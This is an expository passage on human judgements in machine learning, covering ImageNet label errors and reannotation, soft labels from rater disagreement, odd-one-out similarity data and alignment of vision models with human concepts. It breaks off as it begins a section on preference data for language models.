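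Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models on ImageNet as a whole, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the 1,428 plainly mislabelled images. On those images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks have enough capacity to learn the systematic mistakes in a dataset. Part of the reversal probably comes from the method, though. The images were selected because a ResNet-50's predictions differed from their labels, and the corrected labels are those predictions, which favours networks that resemble ResNet-50.

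### Questions that suggest the answer

ImageNet's workers had checked one proposed name at a time, without knowing the others on the list. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested how much this mattered on 10,000 images from the validation set. For each image, they combined the ImageNet label with the top five guesses from each of ten models, which gave about 14 names, and asked workers about each name separately. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other name at least as often as ImageNet's label. They sometimes accepted up to ten names for what they took to be a single object. A worker who doesn't know that ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier has little reason to reject the breed proposed.

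Tsipras and colleagues then showed other workers the most popular names for an image side by side, and asked them to choose one name per object and identify the main object. These workers selected far fewer names, so much of the earlier confusion came from the question rather than from the workers' ignorance. Their name for the main object still matched ImageNet's label for only about 80% of the images, although that label was always among the few options.

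When workers would have accepted several names for an image, its label was the name used in the search query. Some categories overlap so much that this choice is close to arbitrary. For example, ImageNet separates "rifle" from "assault rifle" and "laptop computer" from "notebook computer". On the most confusable pairs, none of the models did much better than chance.

More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two categories. For 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. For example, ImageNet may label a photograph "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, when workers think the main object is the military uniform under it. Models gave ImageNet's label for such photographs far more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. Pictures found by searching for the helmet usually include a uniform,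 but pictures found by searching for uniforms rarely include the helmet. A model can therefore learn to answer "pickelhaube" when both appear, a shortcut that raises its test score even though nothing in the picture makes the helmet the right answer.

Scoring by a single label also marks some correct answers as wrong. All the models were at least ten percentage points less accurate on images with several objects than on the rest. When Tsipras and colleagues accepted the name of any object in the image, the difference almost disappeared.

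### A second ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet validation images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the models had become too closely fitted to those images. They collected 10,000 new images from a similar period on Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet had also used. At least ten workers judged each image under instructions close to the originals, and the team removed wrong labels by hand. Every model was less accurate on the new images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the Toronto network that won in 2012 fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

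Accuracy on the new images followed a straight line, new = 1.11 × old − 20.2, with both in percentages. A model with 60% on the old images would get 46.4% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%, so a 20-point lead would grow to about 22. The order of the models hardly changed. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, so the progress on ImageNet was not just an adaptation to 50,000 particular photographs.

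Recht and colleagues thought the new images were harder, and traced this to the workers' votes. They built three versions of the test from the same pool of candidate images. The labels were correct in all three, but the versions differed in how many workers had accepted each image.

| How the team chose the images | Average share of workers accepting the label | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
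| To match the acceptance rates of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first and last rows differ by about 14 points, which is as large as the spread among nearly all the convolutional networks in the study. A photograph that everyone accepts is probably a clear and typical example of its category, so a test score depends heavily on how typical the examples are.

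The first version was meant to be as hard as the original, but models did much worse on it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argues that the matching was biased because a few votes give only a rough measure of an image's acceptance rate. Suppose the candidates for a category include 1,000 images that half of all people would accept and 100 that 80% would accept. The probability that an image gets exactly eight yes votes from ten workers is 4.4% if its true rate is 50%, and 30.2% if its true rate is 80%. About 44 of the 1,000 and 30 of the 100 will therefore get eight votes, and their true rates will average only 62%. ImageNet's builders had already filtered out many poor candidates. If the mixture were reversed, with 100 images at 50% and 1,000 at 80%, the images with eight votes would have a true average very close to 80%. Matching new images to ImageNet's by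 their votes would therefore produce a harder test.

On this account, at least part of the drop comes from how the team selected the images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in the human annotation, and stressed that models should not be so sensitive to them. The two views are compatible, because selecting harder images lowers a score only if the models have trouble with them.

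In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled ImageNet's original images by a more careful procedure. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones. The original labels were also no longer the best predictors of the new ones. The smaller gains can be reconciled with the straight line that Recht and colleagues found, on which gains carried over in full, because Recht and colleagues had copied ImageNet's labelling procedure as well as its sources. A model that had learned the biases of that procedure would therefore have kept its advantage.

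### Labelling ImageNet again in 2026

By 2020, according to Tsipras and colleagues, workers accepted the best models' answers almost as often as ImageNet's own labels, so ordinary crowd workers could no longer tell whether a further gain in accuracy was real. For the largest re-examination since then, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators. The annotators studied related categories together, wrote down definitions and drew a box around each object, with suggestions from several models on the screen.

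They found that about 12% of the validation labels were wrong. The label named the wrong category in 8.3% of the images, and another 3.8% contained nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) had earlier reported that about 5% of images had no correct category, based on a partial relabelling that left out most wildlife. Some errors took research to identify. The annotators learned that one "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a North American snake that looks almost identical, by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

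A third of the images had more than one correct label, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier audits. The photographs had not changed, so the difference comes from how hard people looked. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. When annotators started labelling specks that they could recognise only by zooming in and considering the surroundings, the team limited the task to objects that a viewer notices at once. The team had also expected to write the rules in advance, but annotators kept raising new questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. The team left that question open, but kept the category and added a mark for toys, drawings and other imitations.

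The new labels raised some models' scores much more than others'. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, an image network trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at 91.4%. On single-category images where the new label contradicts the old one, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%. Like the ranking of NASNet and ResNet-18, this suggests that models trained on ImageNet's labels also learn the labels' mistakes. However, the annotators saw suggestions from general-purpose models while checking their work, which may have biased some labels towards GPT-5.4's answers. The annotators were also all Europeans without expert knowledge of wildlife, and their final check was still under way.

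Wrong labels are especially common in tests that researchers build from the pictures models get wrong, so a model may score low on such a test even when its answers are right. Suppose 12% of labels are wrong, and a model disagrees with 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. Wrong labels then cause apparent failures on 10.8% of all images, and the model's own mistakes cause them on 8.8%, so 55% of its apparent failures are labelling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that between 36% and 44% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 difficult pictures, have a wrong label.

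### Keeping the disagreement

While these audits all looked for better answers, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues recorded how people's answers to each image varied, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, including cat, dog, ship and truck. On Mechanical Turk, 2,571 people each sorted 200 images in about 15 minutes for $1.50, and the wages came to less than $4,000. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. Most of the uncertainty came from about 30% of the images.

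These judgements give each image a soft label, a spread over answers such as 70% cat and 30% dog. An ordinary, or hard, label would be just "cat". The loss for a soft label is −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of people who chose label i and pᵢ is the model's probability for it. With a hard label, one q is 1 and the rest are 0, so the loss is the usual −log p, where p is the model's probability for that label.

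| Model's probabilities | Loss with the hard label "cat" | Loss with 70% cat, 30% dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 cat, 0.50 dog | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 cat, 0.30 dog | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 cat, 0.01 dog | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Training on the hard label pushes the model towards certainty that the image shows a cat, even if three people in ten saw a dog, while training on the soft label pushes it towards a probability of 0.7. The slope of the loss with respect to the score for cat is p − q, where p is the model's probability for cat and q is the label's. At p = 0.7 the slope is −0.3 for the hard label, so training keeps raising the score, and 0 for the soft one.

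A dataset can also convey this information one answer at a time. If the model gets a randomly chosen person's answer each time it processes the picture, the answer is "cat" seven times in ten, and the average slope is 0.7 × (p − 1) + 0.3 × p = p − 0.7, as before. Majority voting removes the information because it turns every 70 to 30 split into "cat".

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on these images with hard labels and again with soft ones. On other CIFAR-10 pictures, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a test set less similar to the training images, in which gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The loss improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 pictures and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the less similar set, largely because the networks were less confident when they were wrong. The networks' second-ranked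 labels also matched people's second choices more often.

Any softening of the labels might have had this effect, so the team tried alternatives on networks that had already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. One alternative gave every cat picture the average spread of people's answers for cats. For a network called VGG, the loss measured against people's answers was 0.54 after further training on hard labels, 0.42 with the category averages and 0.34 with each picture's own soft label. On a separate set of similar pictures with ordinary labels, the three losses were 0.62, 0.51 and 0.49. The individual soft labels thus brought VGG closer to people's answers than the averages did, but the averages gave most of the benefit on the separate set. For another network, PyramidNet, the averages did slightly better on that set than the individual soft labels.

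The claim that soft labels make networks more robust also needs qualifying. Peterson and colleagues tested the networks with adversarial attacks, which change each pixel very slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. After a one-step attack, networks trained on soft labels had roughly half the loss of those trained on hard labels, so they were harder to push into confident mistakes. Their accuracy was also higher for five of the eight designs, with the largest gain from 17% to 29%. But the lower loss would be partly expected from networks that are less confident in general. Under a stronger attack that repeats the step many times, accuracy fell to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft ones.

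### Categories of people

People disagreed about CIFAR-10's images mostly because the pictures are so small. The photographer knew whether the animal was a cat, and a sharper copy would settle most of the disagreements. But people can also disagree about what a category includes, such as whether bookends are furniture, and a better photograph doesn't resolve that. Some of ImageNet's categories were far more contentious than furniture.

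ImageNet took its nouns from WordNet, which includes many words for people. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to how the full collection labelled photographs of real people, gathered from the web. The labels included "loser", "hypocrite" and "kleptomaniac", as well as racist and sexist insults. Crawford and Paglen also launched a website, ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see which of these labels a model gave them.

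ImageNet asked workers which photographs showed a given category, which helps explain how such labels survived checking. A worker asked to pick out photographs of a kleptomaniac cannot tell from a face, but can still click on the ones that seem to fit. If all ten workers click on the same man, the dataset records a shared stereotype as a high-confidence label. More votes, better workers or soft labels would not help, because the category does not depend on anything visible in a photograph.

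ImageNet's builders were reviewing these categories themselves, and Kaiyu Yang and colleagues published the results in 2020. Of 2,832 categories of people, they judged 1,593 unsafe because the word is offensive either in itself or in some contexts. They removed these along with about 600,000 images. They then had crowd workers rate how easy it is to picture each of the remaining 1,239 categories, and only 158 passed, about 6% of the original number. The 1,000 categories of the yearly challenge include very few kinds of people, such as scuba divers and baseball players, so the removal had little effect on the scores that researchers compare.

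### Whose answer counts

Removing a disputed category works only if nobody has to decide what belongs in it. A website has to delete a comment or leave it up, even if readers disagree about whether it is toxic. Keeping all the ratings at least makes the rule for deciding explicit. If three raters in ten call a comment toxic, a majority rule leaves it up, while a site for children might delete anything that a fifth of raters object to. If a dataset stores only the majority's answer, its users can't apply a different rule.

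Even a soft label can hide differences between groups of raters. Suppose a hundred people rate a comment about a minority, and ten of them belong to it. If eight of those ten and nine of the other ninety call the comment toxic, the soft label is 17% toxic, just as it would be if both groups objected at the same rate. To tell the two cases apart, a dataset has to record each answer with some information about who gave it. DICES, which Google researchers released in 2023, does this for ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations. In one part, more than a hundred people rated each of 350 conversations, and the records include each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity.

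Such records are expensive because comparing several groups takes far more raters than the three to five that most labelling projects pay for. If 80% of a group would object to a comment, an estimate from ten of its members is typically off by about 13 points. A model trained on the records could predict each group's answer separately, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group. That is a judgement about fairness, which a larger sample would not settle. For a comment that insults a minority, there is a good case for relying mainly on the answers of its members.

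Keeping every answer also means keeping careless ones, so Peterson and colleagues inserted an obvious picture after every 20 trials and excluded anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. This removed only 14 people. Obvious pictures make a good check because a careful worker with unusual opinions will still pass. A check that used difficult pictures and treated the majority's answer as correct would have removed people for disagreeing. Dawid and Skene's method carries a similar risk because it assumes each item has one true answer, so it would estimate low accuracy for a minority who consistently disagreed with the majority.

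With ten possible answers, the pattern of responses also helps separate careless clicks from real disagreement. If 5% of workers click at random on a picture that everyone else recognises as a cat, each wrong label, including "truck", gets about 0.5% of the answers. If 5% of careful workers mistake the cat for a dog, "dog" gets the whole 5%. A yes-or-no question about toxicity doesn't produce such a pattern, because a careless click looks the same as a dissenting opinion. Asking the same person twice can expose random clicking, but careful people can also contradict their earlier answers, as the Princeton students did when they judged bookends.

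## Measuring human concepts and training vision models to match them, 2016 to 2026

### The odd one out

Soft labels mostly record which things people mistake for one another, so they contain little information about how similar people find things they never confuse. For example, people hardly ever mistake a cat for a cow or a lorry, but most people would say a cat is more like a cow than a lorry. To measure these similarities, psychologists had to ask about them directly, and they used the same crowd of workers that had been labelling pictures.

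One approach is to have people describe objects, as Rosch and Mervis did. A 2005 study collected 2,526 properties of 541 objects this way. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, list the drawbacks. A property is either present or absent, with no degrees. People also leave out properties that most objects share. For example, few would mention that one can throw a tomato. When people instead rate similarity on a scale, one person's 5 may be another's 7.

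The odd-one-out task avoids these problems. A person sees three uncaptioned photographs and picks the one least like the other two, without having to explain why. This amounts to picking the most similar pair. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. A tomato and milk go together as food when the third object is a table, but if wine replaces the table, the milk may go with the wine. With a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could pair with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

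Zheng and colleagues used THINGS, a set of 1,854 objects. According to *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, the creators of THINGS sampled the objects systematically from nouns for things that can be photographed, at the basic level of "dog", "car" and "spaghetti". The odd-one-out task used one photograph per object. The objects form 1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 6, or about 1.06 billion, possible sets of three. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,450,119 usable answers on Mechanical Turk, enough for about one set in 730. They excluded another 137,281 because the workers answered unusually fast, favoured one position on the screen or left answers empty.

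### From choices to dimensions

To predict the answers nobody had given, the team built a model called SPoSE, short for Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding. It assigns each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. The similarity of objects i and j, written xᵢ·xⱼ, is the result of multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products. The probability that a person picks k as the odd one out is then

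P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for being an animal and one for belonging in a house. The dog has 1.4 and 0.5, the cat has 1.25 and 0.5, and the spoon has 0 and 1. The similarity of dog and cat is 1.4 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.0, and the spoon's similarity to either animal is 0.5. The spoon is the odd one out with probability exp(2.0) / [exp(2.0) + exp(0.5) + exp(0.5)] = 7.39 / 10.69, or 0.69. The dog and the cat each have a probability of 0.15.

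Fitting starts from lists of random numbers and changes them to lower the usual loss, −log P for the answer each worker gave. The loss also includes a small penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers, so a number stays above zero only if it improves the predictions by enough to offset the penalty it adds. Zheng and colleagues began with 90 numbers per object. The penalty shrank many of them almost to zero for every object, leaving 49, which researchers call dimensions. A typical object had values above zero on 14 of them.

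Because no value can be negative, a dimension can only add to the similarity of two objects, so a dog and a spoon do not count as more alike just because neither has wheels. Having no negative values also makes the dimensions easier to interpret, since a high value means that the object has a lot of something. The program is not told what the dimensions should mean, but a person can usually work it out by looking at the objects that score highest on each one. Some dimensions are kinds of thing, such as animals or food, and others are visible qualities, such as being red or round.

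No model can predict every answer, because people give different answers to the same question. To estimate the limit, Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 new sets and kept the 614 sets that still had at least 20 answers after quality checks. On average, 67.3% of people gave the most common answer, so no model could be right more often than that. SPoSE was right 63.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Predictions based on which words occur together in large collections of text were right at most 49.3% of the time. The estimated limit is probably a little too high, because with so few answers per set, chance tends to make the most common answer look more popular than it is.

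A harder test used 48 objects from 48 different categories, which ruled out easy pairs like dog and cat. The team refitted the model without any set that contained two of the 48, then collected answers for all 17,296 sets of three among them. The model's similarities correlated at 0.90 with those from the new answers, compared with 0.39 for the best text-based lists.

SPoSE's dimensions predicted typicality ratings with a median correlation of 0.55 and sorted objects into 23 categories with 85% accuracy, but the best text-based lists did equally well on both tasks. Text apparently contains much more information about which birds are typical than about which of three unrelated objects people will choose as the odd one out.

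### How many dimensions there are

*Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presented the 49 dimensions to psychologists as a description of how people represent objects. But the number of dimensions varies. In eleven further runs from different random starting points, Zheng and colleagues got between 47 and 50 dimensions, of which about 39 closely matched between any two runs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* reports that more answers produced more dimensions, even after the predictions had stopped improving. With about 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, the number rose to 66.

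*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) analysed the same answers by another method and needed only 35 dimensions. Its predictions were right 63.97% of the time, compared with 64.12% for the 66 dimensions. The data therefore support the conclusion that people use a few dozen properties to compare objects, but not any exact number.

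The method has spread to other subjects. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used the 66 object dimensions to predict brain responses to pictures. The original data were limited because the answers concerned particular photographs. If the apple in the task was red, "apple" got a high value for redness, which is wrong for a picture of a green apple. The researchers therefore used a version of CLIP to estimate separate values for every photograph.

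The objects are also all things one can photograph. Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, thought the task could extend to abstract concepts if people saw words instead of pictures. SPoSE also pools everyone's answers, so, like a soft label, it does not distinguish disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty.

### Prototypes and exemplars on photographs

Large sets of crowd judgements also let psychologists return to the dispute between prototype and exemplar theory. Laboratory experiments had mostly favoured exemplars, but they used simple artificial pictures whose features the researchers could list by hand, which nobody can do for a photograph of a frog. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) took the features from neural networks instead and tried to predict the half a million answers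 in CIFAR-10H.

Both theories become formulas once each picture is a list of numbers, y. In the prototype model, a category C has an average, μ, over its members, and the picture's similarity to the category falls with its squared distance from that average:

S(y, C) = exp(−|y − μ|²).

In the exemplar model, the person compares the picture with every remembered member x and adds up the similarities:

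S(y, C) = Σ exp(−β|y − x|²),

where β sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. In both models, the probability of choosing C is S(y, C)^γ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the categories. A larger γ makes people's choices more predictable.

The two models can disagree about an ostrich. Suppose each picture is described by a single number, and someone has seen three songbirds at 0, an ostrich at 4 and four horses at 6. A second ostrich then appears at 4. The average bird is at 1 and the average horse at 6, so the new ostrich's squared distances from them are 9 and 4. With β and γ both equal to 1, the prototype model gives "bird" a probability of exp(−9) / [exp(−9) + exp(−4)], or 0.7%. In the exemplar model, the first ostrich contributes exp(0) = 1 to the birds' total and the songbirds add almost nothing, while the four horses contribute 4 × exp(−4) = 0.07, so "bird"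 gets a probability of 93%.

Battleday and colleagues tried four sources of features. Two were convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10's labels, one of them a small version of the Toronto network. The third was a network trained without labels, and the fourth was a set of hand-designed edge measurements from before 2012. The source mattered more than the psychological theory. All the models predicted people's answers poorly from the last two sources and far better from the two networks trained on labels.

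For each source, the best model was a kind of prototype model, even though the exemplar models compared every picture with 1,000 members of each category. The simple prototype model above was never the best, and it did worse than the networks' own label probabilities. The best versions used people's answers to adjust either the positions of the prototypes or the weight of each feature. Battleday and colleagues suggest that people learn features early in life that make natural categories easy to separate, and that remembered examples help with artificial pictures because these cut across those features.

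The networks may partly explain this result. Their training arranges the ten categories so that a final layer can separate them with flat boundaries, and the boundaries of a basic prototype model are also flat. The result is good evidence that prototypes are sufficient when the features are right, but weaker evidence that people store prototypes, particularly because ten categories like frogs and ships include few cases that are hard to classify.

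### Which networks group things as people do

In that work, network features helped to explain people's judgments. Researchers can also use the same kind of data to test the networks, by measuring their representational alignment, which is how closely a model's similarities between things match the similarities people see. Between 2016 and 2018, for example, Joshua Peterson, Joshua Abbott and Thomas Griffiths compared a handful of networks with people's similarity ratings for small sets of pictures. THINGS made much larger comparisons possible.

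In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested a wide range of image networks on the odd-one-out task. For each set of three photographs, they computed which two had the most similar representations in the network and counted the third as the network's answer. They then checked how often this matched the answer a person had given.

A network's accuracy on ImageNet barely correlated with its agreement with people (0.10). Networks of different designs trained with the same loss agreed with people about equally often, although their ImageNet accuracies varied widely. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones. But changing the loss used to train a single design, ResNet-50, changed agreement substantially. The ordinary loss for labels ignores similarity, so it is not surprising that a network can get better at naming images without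 getting closer to people's judgements.

Training data also mattered. Models trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, or on collections larger and more varied than ImageNet came closest to people. But networks trained on Ecoset, a collection designed partly to make networks see more as people do, agreed with people less than those trained on ImageNet.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the networks had the right information but gave it the wrong weight. They fitted a table of numbers to people's answers about some objects, multiplied each representation by it, and tested the result on other objects. The table can stretch some directions in the representation and shrink others. If a representation reflects both how green a thing is and whether it is alive, the table can reduce the effect of greenness, but it cannot add information that the representation lacks.

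This greatly increased agreement. Agreement also rose on two other datasets, in which people had placed similar pictures close together on a screen, so the table had captured more than a peculiarity of the odd-one-out task. The best networks reached 60% to 61.5%, compared with 64% for a model fitted directly to people's choices and a limit of about 67%. Food and animals were easy to recover this way, but sports equipment and royal objects were difficult.

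The models trained on captions all reached about the same level, whether they had learned from 400 million images or 6.6 billion. The researchers concluded that even more data would probably not close the gap. They based this forecast on models available in 2022. They had also tried only linear adjustments of this kind, so the missing information may have been present in a form their method could not extract.

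### The same choice for different reasons

A percentage of matching answers does not explain why a network differs from people. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for the reasons by treating a network as another participant. They generated 20 million odd-one-out answers from VGG-16, the network that had matched shape least often when Geirhos and colleagues tested images with conflicting shapes and textures. They then used *VICE* (2022), a successor to SPoSE that also estimates how uncertain each number is, to fit dimensions to the network's answers and to people's.

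The human set had 68 dimensions and the network's had 70. Two experts judged whether each dimension described what things look like, what they are, or both, without knowing which set it came from. Most of the human dimensions described what things are, while most of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same pattern. CLIP's dimensions were less visual than VGG-16's but more visual than people's, even though its training captions describe what things are.

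Some human and network dimensions looked alike until the researchers compared them object by object. The human animal dimension had consistently high values for animals, while the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages, wire mesh and various natural objects. Cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals, so the network may have learned a shortcut, like using grass to recognize cows. Another pair seemed to concern string, but the network's version included other thin, curved things.

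VGG-16 also had dimensions for round, box-shaped and tube-shaped objects, so it had learned something about shape despite its results in Geirhos and colleagues' tests.

Overall, the network's similarities correlated with people's at 0.55, and in a sizeable share of cases the network and people chose the same odd one out using different dimensions. For example, a person might set aside a spoon because the other two objects are animals, while a network does so because the other two are furry. The two could then disagree on a set that includes a fur hat. A network can therefore score highly on the task with concepts quite different from people's.

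Mahner and colleagues accept that people may also rely heavily on appearance when they recognise an object at a glance, and think about what it is only when asked to compare objects. If so, the networks may resemble human recognition more than the odd-one-out results suggest, but they would still not reproduce the similarities that people report.

### Training models on human similarities

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) presents AligNet as a way to teach vision models the broad groupings they lack. Image networks usually place one breed of dog near another, but they much less consistently group dogs with fish as animals. The human answers in THINGS cover only 1,854 photographs, far too few to retrain a large network, so the team, mostly at Google DeepMind, used those answers to build a program that could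 produce more.

The first step is to build this program, called the teacher. The researchers took SigLIP, a large model trained on captioned images, and kept its weights fixed. They fitted a table of numbers that adjusts its representations to match people's answers, much as in the 2022 study, but with two changes. First, the targets were probabilities instead of single answers. Hardly any set in THINGS had been answered more than once, so the researchers could not count votes and used VICE to estimate how people would have divided. Second, they added a penalty for distorting the original representations too much, so that the adjustment would rearrange the broad groups without scrambling the differences between breeds. The teacher's answers matched people's on 61.7% of the test questions, where the limit was 66.7%.

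In the second step, the teacher answers new questions. The researchers ran it on ImageNet's training photographs and used a standard program to group the resulting representations into clusters, which corresponded to broad categories. They then drew sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each possible odd one out. This method can produce any number of questions and answers without further payment, but all the new answers come from a model's imitation of people and include its mistakes.

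The third step retrains another vision model, the student. For each set of three, the student's similarities give three probabilities, q, by the same formula as in SPoSE, and training brings them closer to the teacher's, p. The loss is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when q equals p. Suppose the teacher gives the spoon a 0.69 probability of being the odd one out and the dog and cat 0.15 each, while the student gives each of them a third. The loss is 0.27. Its slope with respect to the dog–cat similarity is 0.33 − 0.69 = −0.36, and with respect to each of the other two similarities it is +0.18. Training therefore moves the dog and cat together and the spoon away from both. Another penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values to preserve its existing abilities.

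The team retrained several student models, which had originally learned from labels, from captions or from images alone. To test them, the team collected Levels, a new set of 473 people's answers to three kinds of odd-one-out question. The figures below show how often a model gave the answer most people gave.

| Question | Models before | Models after | One person against the majority of the others |
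|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different kinds of thing | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three things of the same kind | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two things from one category and one from another | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains came on the broad comparisons, where the weakest model started just above the 33% expected from guessing. On comparisons within a kind, the weaker models caught up with the best one, but the best score stayed the same. Models trained on labels already did well on category boundaries, so they had little to gain there.

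Two of the results after training are higher than the human figure. The student models were trained on a summary of thousands of people's answers, so they predict the average person's answers better than another individual can. For example, if 62% of people give the majority answer to every question, a typical person matches the majority 62% of the time, but a program that always predicted the majority answer would score 100%. The higher results therefore do not mean that the models understand similarity better than people do.

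The students also became uncertain about the same questions as people. On the broad comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 before retraining to about 0.5 afterwards. Nobody had trained the models on response times, so this is some evidence that they had learned more than a list of answers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models that accept pictures, did about as well on Levels as the better vision models before retraining. These Gemini models are no longer among the strongest, so the result doesn't show how the systems of 2026 would do.

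### Whether closer alignment helps

Training vision models to match human concepts is clearly useful for modelling human judgement, but it is less certain to improve the models' performance on other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on several such tasks, each time training only a simple final layer on top of the new representations.

In the first test, the final layer learned from one labelled example of each category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and one model's accuracy on photographs of pets rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. Pictures of lizards illustrate why this might happen. In one network, they had been close to plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after the retraining they moved towards other animals. If the only labelled example of "animal" is a lizard, a network with the new arrangement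 will be far better at classifying a dog.

A second test used different kinds of things from those in the training examples, as when a program trained on some breeds of dog must recognise others. All the models improved on all four datasets of this type. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image models tend to get wrong. According to Mahner and colleagues, a separate 2024 study also found that aligning networks with people can make them more robust.

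Some of these gains may not come from human judgement. The teacher was a large model that had learned from captioned images, and a student may improve simply by imitating a strong model. The researchers also compared AligNet with a version that lacked the human alignment. Where the two disagreed about which things were similar, every participant agreed with AligNet more often than not. This shows that the human answers made the model more like people, but the comparison alone does not show how much they contributed to the gains on pets or unfamiliar breeds.

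The preprint of the AligNet paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), describes two adjustments from the same group's 2023 study. One aimed only to match people's answers, and the other also preserved the network's finer distinctions. The first agreed with people slightly better but did worse on other tasks. AligNet's penalties are largely meant to prevent this, and its researchers report hardly any such trade-off when they adjusted the teacher. Alignment may therefore help mainly by adding the broad groups that image networks lack, and training further for agreement with THINGS could start to erase details that people ignore when they compare a dog, a cat and a spoon.

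The earlier ImageNet finding also suggests that good performance does not generally require agreement with people, since the most accurate networks were not the ones that agreed with people most. Alignment seems to help mainly when a system has few examples or meets unfamiliar ones, because it then has to rely on which things it treats as alike. A system can perform well without alignment when it has a thousand labelled examples of every category and is tested on examples of the same sort.

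*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) extends the approach by using dimensions from SPoSE to align models that handle both pictures and text. Researchers using any such method also have to decide whose similarity judgements to copy. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that these may differ between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement contains errors and contradictions that a technical system may work better without. Almost anyone shown a death cap, an edible mushroom and a spoon would pick the spoon as the odd one out, but a program that identifies mushrooms for foragers has to distinguish clearly between the two mushrooms.

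## Human preference data for language models, 2017 to 2026

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote for other purposes. In pre-training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The loss is the usual −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. That word serves as the label, so developers do not have to pay people to label the text. They came to pay people to judge what the models wrote instead.

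They needed these judgements because a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily useful. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story assignments. That is a reasonable prediction of the text on a web page of writing exercises, but it doesn't help someone who wants a story. Nobody can write down a formula for a good story, a good summary or a helpful answer, but people can recognise examples of them, as they can recognise games without being able to define them.

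### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed how a machine could learn such a goal from people's choices. They used reinforcement learning with simulated robots and video games. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes to get more reward. The reward usually comes from a formula, such as the score in a game. But it is hard to write a formula for scrambling an egg, and a person can't reward every action by hand when the program needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

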